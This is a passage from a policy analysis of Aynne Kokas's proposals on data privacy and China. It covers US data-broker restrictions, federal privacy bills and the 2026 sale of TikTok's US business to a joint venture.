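In 2021 Kokas wanted to stop data transfers to "non-allied countries", and in 2024 she wanted rules that applied to companies regardless of nationality. These aims are compatible, because a law can set the same limits for every company and still restrict transfers to some countries more than others.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already does this. A company of any nationality may send personal data freely to a country whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. To send it elsewhere, the company usually needs extra safeguards, such as approved contracts. Kokas cited this system in both rounds of testimony. She told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that Japanese officials had described how the lack of such an agreement with the United States hindered trade and joint efforts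 against Chinese data gathering.

However, "non-allied" is the wrong test for such a system. The EU's highest court struck down data transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance, even though the United States is Europe's main military ally. A test based on a country's laws would also suit Kokas better, because China would fail it for lack of independent courts and nobody would have to judge people by their nationality.

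The CPTPP fits less well. The agreement requires members to protect personal information but also to let business data cross borders, with exceptions for public policy and security. Kokas noted in 2023 that China was trying to join. If China and the United States were both members, the United States would have to rely on those exceptions to keep data from going to China.

Kokas also argued in the Los Angeles Times that China is "ahead of the U.S." in protecting consumers' data from companies. She cited China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which she said largely aligns with the GDPR. Both laws make companies justify their use of personal data, limit collection to a stated purpose, and let people see, correct and delete what a company holds. Americans in states without a privacy law have no such general rights.

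That is accurate but incomplete, and Kokas said in the same passage that China allows "alarmingly broad government access to data". In 2023 she had described the same Chinese law as a means of control, because it requires a security assessment by the internet regulator for some data transfers abroad. The comparison is also a stronger criticism of the federal government than of the states. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), and Californians could delete their information from all data brokers in one step.

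### The narrower rules already in force

Since 2024 the United States has restricted the flow of data to China without passing a general privacy law. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, the companion to the divest-or-ban law, bars data brokers from transferring sensitive data to foreign adversaries and companies they control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. But the act defines a broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the person, so a weather app could legally sell its own users' location data to a Chinese company under the act.

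The Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, which took effect in April 2025, covers that sale. It forbids American companies from selling bulk sensitive data to buyers in China and five other countries, or to buyers tied to them. Precise location data counts as bulk if it comes from more than 1,000 devices within a year, but the ban covers any amount of location data from listed government sites. An American company selling to a buyer in another foreign country must have the buyer agree by contract not to resell the data to China. The rule allows hiring, supplier and investment deals that would give people in China access to bulk data only if the company meets federal security requirements.

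The contract requirement directly addresses the problem Kokas raises about swing states, though a promise from a broker in a third country is hard to check. The rule also mostly avoids her objection to targeting people by national origin, because it normally treats anyone living in the United States as an American, whatever their citizenship.

### Four ways to lose a location history

If someone in Virginia drives to a naval base every weekday and a phone records each trip, that record could reach China by at least four routes. The table compares a ban on one app, a rule against selling data to China, and a strict comprehensive law that bars companies from collecting location data they don't need and from selling the location data they do collect.

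| Route to China | App ban | Rule on foreign sales | Strict comprehensive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned social media app | Closes it for that app | Leaves it open | Narrows it |
| Chinese-owned game | Leaves it open unless the ban covers the game | Leaves it open | Nearly closes it |
| Data broker | Leaves it open | Closes direct sales | Closes most of it |
| American firm operating in China | Leaves it open | Leaves it open unless the rule covers staff access | Narrows it |

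A Chinese-owned social media app collects the record itself, so there is no sale to forbid. Banning the app stops further collection but doesn't erase trips already stored on a server in China. A strict privacy law would let the app keep location data only for features that use it, such as showing nearby videos, but Chinese authorities could still demand the data it kept. This is the route on which a ban or a change of owner clearly works better than Kokas's law, even before considering who controls the recommendation algorithm.

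Games support her argument better. She told the Senate Finance Committee that the Chinese company Tencent wholly or partly owned the makers of Fortnite and League of Legends. A ban on TikTok doesn't affect either game. The president might be able to use the divest-or-ban law against games that let players chat, but only one game at a time. Most games don't need players' precise locations, so a law against unnecessary collection would remove nearly all of the data without anyone having to investigate the owner.

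The broker route might begin with an American weather app, which needs to know roughly where the driver is. The app sells the driver's location history to a broker, which sells it to a company working for Chinese intelligence. The 2024 law and the Justice Department rule both forbid the second sale if the broker knows who the buyer is, but a buyer in a third country can hide its identity. A strict privacy law would stop the first sale, so the broker would have no location history to sell. It would also protect the driver from American stalkers and blackmailers, which the rules about China don't try to do.

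In the fourth case, the driver uses an American fitness app with engineers in Shanghai. Nobody sells the data, but the engineers can open the files, and the police can pressure them. Kokas made a similar point about Zoom's Chinese operations in 2020. The Justice Department rule does more here than an ordinary ban on sales, because it requires the company to secure bulk data against access by staff in China. A comprehensive law would do as much only if it included transfer rules like Europe's. Without them, it could reduce how much history the app keeps, but the app would still need to record each run.

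Hacking is a fifth route, and rules about lawful transfers don't stop it. If companies kept less data, hackers who broke in would do less damage. The 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management exposed the records of 22.5 million Americans, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026). Kokas's law wouldn't have helped there, because the office is a government agency and needed the information for security clearances.

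The narrower measures therefore do much of what Kokas asked for in 2021. They restrict the broker sales she had warned senators about, and the Justice Department's rule also covers some business partnerships. They don't address her complaint that American companies may gather almost any data. They also have the drawback she predicted, because companies must work out what data they hold, who is buying it and who controls the buyer. A strict comprehensive law would reduce that work, but the example suggests that the Justice Department's rule would still be useful.

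### The bills in Congress and the objections to them

Congress came closest to Kokas's proposal in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited data collection by companies in most sectors, overridden many state laws and allowed some private lawsuits. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached a vote in the full House. In 2023 Kokas conceded that the bill had problems but still called it "a step forward". Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024 when the same committee canceled a session to vote on it.

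House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, sponsored by Representative John Joyce. Roll Call reported from the June 3 hearing that the bill would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it.

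The bill would create a single national law of the kind Kokas wants, but she would have reason to find it weak. Companies could collect data that was "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes they chose and disclosed themselves. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the committee that this was a step back from earlier bipartisan bills, since few consumers read privacy policies and none can change them. Some Republicans also had doubts about consent. Representative Cliff Bentz, who has the same problem as Kokas's students, said he often scrolls through policies and automatically clicks "yes".

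Businesses worry about cost, but those at the hearing wanted a national law. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small companies were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Kokas made the same argument about state laws in 2023. But a national law saves companies money mainly if it replaces the state laws. If states can go further, a company may have one more set of rules to follow. Kokas hasn't decided whether a national law should replace state laws, so she can't promise businesses simpler rules.

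A strict law would also cost companies revenue, because many make money from data they don't strictly need. Kokas acknowledged this to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, saying that light regulation had enriched the country, and probably her own retirement account, through the growth of technology stocks. But she argues that technology companies no longer have the same incentives to serve American security interests. That is a reason to accept some lost revenue, but she doesn't estimate how much.

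People who otherwise agree with Kokas are most likely to divide over whether a national law should override state laws. Frank Pallone, who had called a national privacy law "the answer" in 2024, opposed the Republican bill's "sweeping" override. He said it would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' ability to have data brokers delete their data through a single request. A weak national law could make it easier for China to buy data about people in those states. The usual compromise is a strong national standard that leaves a few state laws in place, and the 2022 bill took roughly that form. It satisfied nearly everyone on the committee but still failed, partly because Californians thought their own law was better.

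That record is the best evidence for people who say Congress won't pass the law Kokas wants. Narrower bills have done better. In June 2026 House negotiators agreed on a children's online safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House passed it that month, although Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) noted a competing measure in the Senate. On September 1 a House subcommittee advanced a separate bill on parental consent, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

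Repeated failures to pass a comprehensive law are a reason not to wait for one, but they don't make it a bad idea. Kokas seemed to accept this in 2023, when the commission's chair, Chris Smith, asked whether it was too late. She said the country would not solve data trafficking but should keep working to reduce it, beginning with the "low hanging fruit". She meant trade agreements and company reporting, but the limits on brokers and bulk sales fit that description better because the US has adopted them, while it has not joined the CPTPP.

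## The 2026 sale of TikTok's US business

While Congress failed to pass a privacy law, the Trump administration arranged a sale of TikTok's US business. The divest-or-ban law took effect on January 19, 2025, and Trump postponed its enforcement four times over the next eight months. On September 25, the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) approved a proposed deal as a qualified divestiture and gave the companies another 120 days to finish it. They closed the deal on January 22, 2026, one day before the deadline.

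The price was very low. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* put the value at about $14 billion, which is roughly what analysts think TikTok's US business earns from advertising in a year. One likely reason is that ByteDance kept much of the business, including the advertising.

### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The new company is the TikTok joint venture, formally TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. Fortune (2025) reported the planned ownership from a company memo:

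- Oracle, an American cloud computing company, Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, hold 15 percent each.
- Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent.
- ByteDance holds 19.9 percent.
- Smaller investors hold the remaining 5 percent.

ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake is just under the law's 20 percent limit, which also counts indirect stakes. The press release announcing the venture, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, names the people behind a few of the investors, such as Michael Dell and Xavier Niel, but doesn't disclose whose money most of the investment firms manage. Outsiders therefore can't check whether indirect Chinese stakes would push the total over the limit.

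The joint venture stores Americans' data in Oracle's US cloud, reviews the app's source code with Oracle's help, and decides what content to remove. It is also supposed to retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data. Most of its seven directors are American, but one is Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, came from TikTok.

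ByteDance keeps the advertising, e-commerce and marketing businesses and runs them through TikTok's other American entities, which Quartz (2026) describes as still under ByteDance's control. Those entities also manage "global product interoperability", which lets American creators reach viewers abroad and gives Americans the worldwide version of TikTok. ByteDance also still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

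### The case for the deal

The White House argues that the deal ends Chinese control while letting Americans keep the app. ByteDance chooses only one director and has no seat on the security committee, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and Oracle monitors software updates, the algorithm and the flow of data. The administration expected TikTok's survival to generate $178 billion in US economic activity over four years.

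The joint venture makes much the same case and adds that outside experts will audit its security program. The program follows several published standards, including the federal security requirements in the Justice Department's bulk data rule.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the arrangement looked a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, presumably Project Texas. But if the joint venture can update the algorithm without engineers in China, the House committee's main reason for distrusting the earlier plan no longer applies.

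Much depends on Oracle, which owns 15 percent of the company it monitors and has an executive on the board. Reporting a serious violation could reduce the value of Oracle's own investment. The administration seems to have seen this problem. Trump's order calls for an agreement between some of the investors and the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, to give those investors a financial reason to follow the security terms, but it doesn't say what that reason would be.

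MacCarthy and Schonander, two outside technology policy specialists, called the venture "potentially promising" but wanted independent checks on its performance. "Honestly, I'm not sure this means anything," said Christo Wilson, a professor at Northeastern University, in the university's *Meet the new TikTok, same as the old TikTok*.

### Kokas's objections

Kokas responded to the deal in *Can the new TikTok deal really protect American democracy?*, an essay for the Miller Center's newsletter. She thinks the deal offers a technical solution to the political question of who should govern the infrastructure of public debate and under what rules.

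Kokas's main objection comes from *Trafficking Data*. Under cyber sovereignty, Beijing expects Chinese companies to answer to it wherever they operate, so restructuring part of TikTok may not keep the Chinese government out. She accepts that ByteDance's stake meets the ownership threshold but writes that the deal "fails to address issues of Chinese-government control over foreign firms".

She is right about the parts that ByteDance kept, because Chinese authorities could demand any advertising and shopping records that ByteDance can see. Her claim is too sweeping about the rest. No American deal could free ByteDance from Chinese law, but this one is meant to make the company's compliance matter less by moving data and content moderation to a separate American company. Beijing might still have leverage through the license, especially if the venture has to renew it.

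Kokas also argues that the deal weakens congressional oversight because the executive branch settled for less than Congress intended. Trump's actions are good evidence for this. He left the law unenforced for a year and promised not to penalize anyone for breaking it during that time. He then approved the sale almost four months before it closed, when the parties had only a framework agreement.

But Congress made this easy. The law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies. The bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee required a public report to Congress before a president could add another app to the law, but not before he approved a sale. It also gave challengers 90 days to contest a president's finding in court. The companies buying and selling TikTok had no reason to sue, and the 90 days, counting from Trump's order, ended about a month before the deal closed.

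Kokas also argues that regulating a platform's infrastructure changes public debate, because rules about algorithms and data centers affect which posts people see. She compares this with the early days of film and television, when the federal government relied on the industry to police itself. She cites scholars who want courts to consider how platform laws affect users' speech as well as companies' editorial choices.

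This brings her closer than she was in 2024 to Douek and Jaffer, who worry about a president's power over platforms. She gives no example of a video that the new owners promoted or buried for political reasons, but the risk is plausible when an administration negotiates who will own an app it could shut down. In 2025, Trump said on Fox News that he expected Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch to join the investors, according to Axios, but neither is on the final list.

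### The ban on continued cooperation

Kokas could have made a stronger legal case by citing the law's ban on any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, which covers both the algorithm and data sharing. In his order, Trump lists the safeguards and declares that the deal complies with the ban, but he never mentions the license.

A spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China had rejected such an arrangement in September 2025, telling Fortune (2025) that there "can't be any shared algorithm with ByteDance". That position may be too strict. It's hard to say that ByteDance and the venture cooperate on operating the algorithm if ByteDance handed over the code once and the venture now runs and changes it alone, though they clearly do if ByteDance still sends updates or gives technical support. Before the deal closed, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Trump which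 of these the arrangement would be.

Retraining a recommendation system on American data can replace the patterns it has learned from users' behavior, but it does not necessarily change the code that determines what the system tries to maximize, or any separate rules that boost or hide certain videos. Someone would have to read the code to find any manipulation there.

The ban on data sharing may be an even bigger problem for the deal. A company selling ads usually needs to know who saw them, and an online shop needs its customers' addresses. To run these businesses inside the app, ByteDance would probably need some agreement about user data with the venture, which is responsible for that data. Using American subsidiaries doesn't avoid the ban, because the law also covers former affiliates in which ByteDance owns at least 20 percent. The deal as published therefore probably doesn't comply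 with the law, although the contracts could contain limits that the companies haven't announced.

### Has Kokas changed her position?

Kokas opposed the House bill in the Los Angeles Times in 2024, and she now faults the deal for falling short of it. This is mostly a change of emphasis. She has argued since 2020 that Chinese companies struggle to refuse their government, and someone can think a law is unwise and still object when a president doesn't carry it out. She still has doubts about the law, which she says blurs the line between regulating security and regulating speech.

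In 2024 the "direction or control" clause troubled Kokas most, because she thought officials would apply it subjectively. With ByteDance's stake at 19.9 percent, that clause is the most obvious way to argue that China still controls the joint venture. Kokas now wants officials to look past the shareholding to Chinese influence, which requires the kind of judgment she didn't trust them to make. The essay does not address this conflict, though she could reply that ByteDance, a Beijing company with well-documented duties to the state, is a much easier case than a startup whose founder happens to be Chinese.

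Kokas ends with three open questions: how the United States can protect people from real security risks without normalizing broad control over online speech, what transparency and oversight would make decisions about platforms accountable to democratic institutions, and how the country should respond to rival models of digital sovereignty. She doesn't repeat her call for a comprehensive federal data law.

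That omission is weak evidence that she has given up on the idea, since the essay is short and concerns one deal. The essay appears to be her latest public statement on TikTok, though she gives many interviews. But she left out a good argument for the law. TikTok's August 2024 privacy policy said the app did not collect precise GPS locations from American users. The policy dated January 22, 2026, the day the deal closed, allows this in some circumstances, according to Patrick K. Lin, a former technology and human rights fellow at Harvard. The app's policy thus allowed it to collect more data under its mostly American owners, and a strict privacy law could have limited that collection whoever owned the app.

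### Scrutiny since the sale

In late May 2026, Markey wrote to the joint venture and to Oracle. In his letter to the venture, he referred to an "ongoing operational relationship" with ByteDance and complained that in four months the venture had released little about its safeguards, not even a timetable for the code review and the retraining. He asked Oracle whether reviewers could detect malicious code that China had hidden in an urgent security patch. His question is a good test because delaying such a patch to inspect it leaves users exposed to hackers.

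Senator Markey's office said he also wanted to know how many algorithms and other systems the venture would retrain. He requested two documents by June 18, Oracle's contract with the venture and the venture's license from ByteDance, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The documents would probably show whether ByteDance still helps run the algorithm.

In July, a dispute began over whether a separate 2022 law still bans TikTok from government phones and computers. The law also covers any successor that ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides. Government lawyers concluded that the administration could use the app again. Mike Masnick, in one of Techdirt's *tiktok ban* posts, mocked them for redefining "owned" and argued that the ban still applied, since ByteDance has a 19.9 percent stake and Americans still use the same app. Masnick's reading seems better because the law names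 TikTok itself and ByteDance developed it, though the lawyers have a point that a minority stake isn't ownership in the usual sense.

Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that Farrell would appear before the House Select Committee on China on September 15. On September 3 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, announced that TikTok had backed out after five months of negotiations. He said the company wanted to avoid broader scrutiny of its child safety practices (House Select Committee on China, *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions*, 2026). He still wanted its executives to testify publicly before the end of the year.

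TikTok has since agreed to a public roundtable on December 15, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which cited the technology publication The Information. Lawmakers plan to ask about China's possible influence over the algorithm and how the company protects Americans' data.
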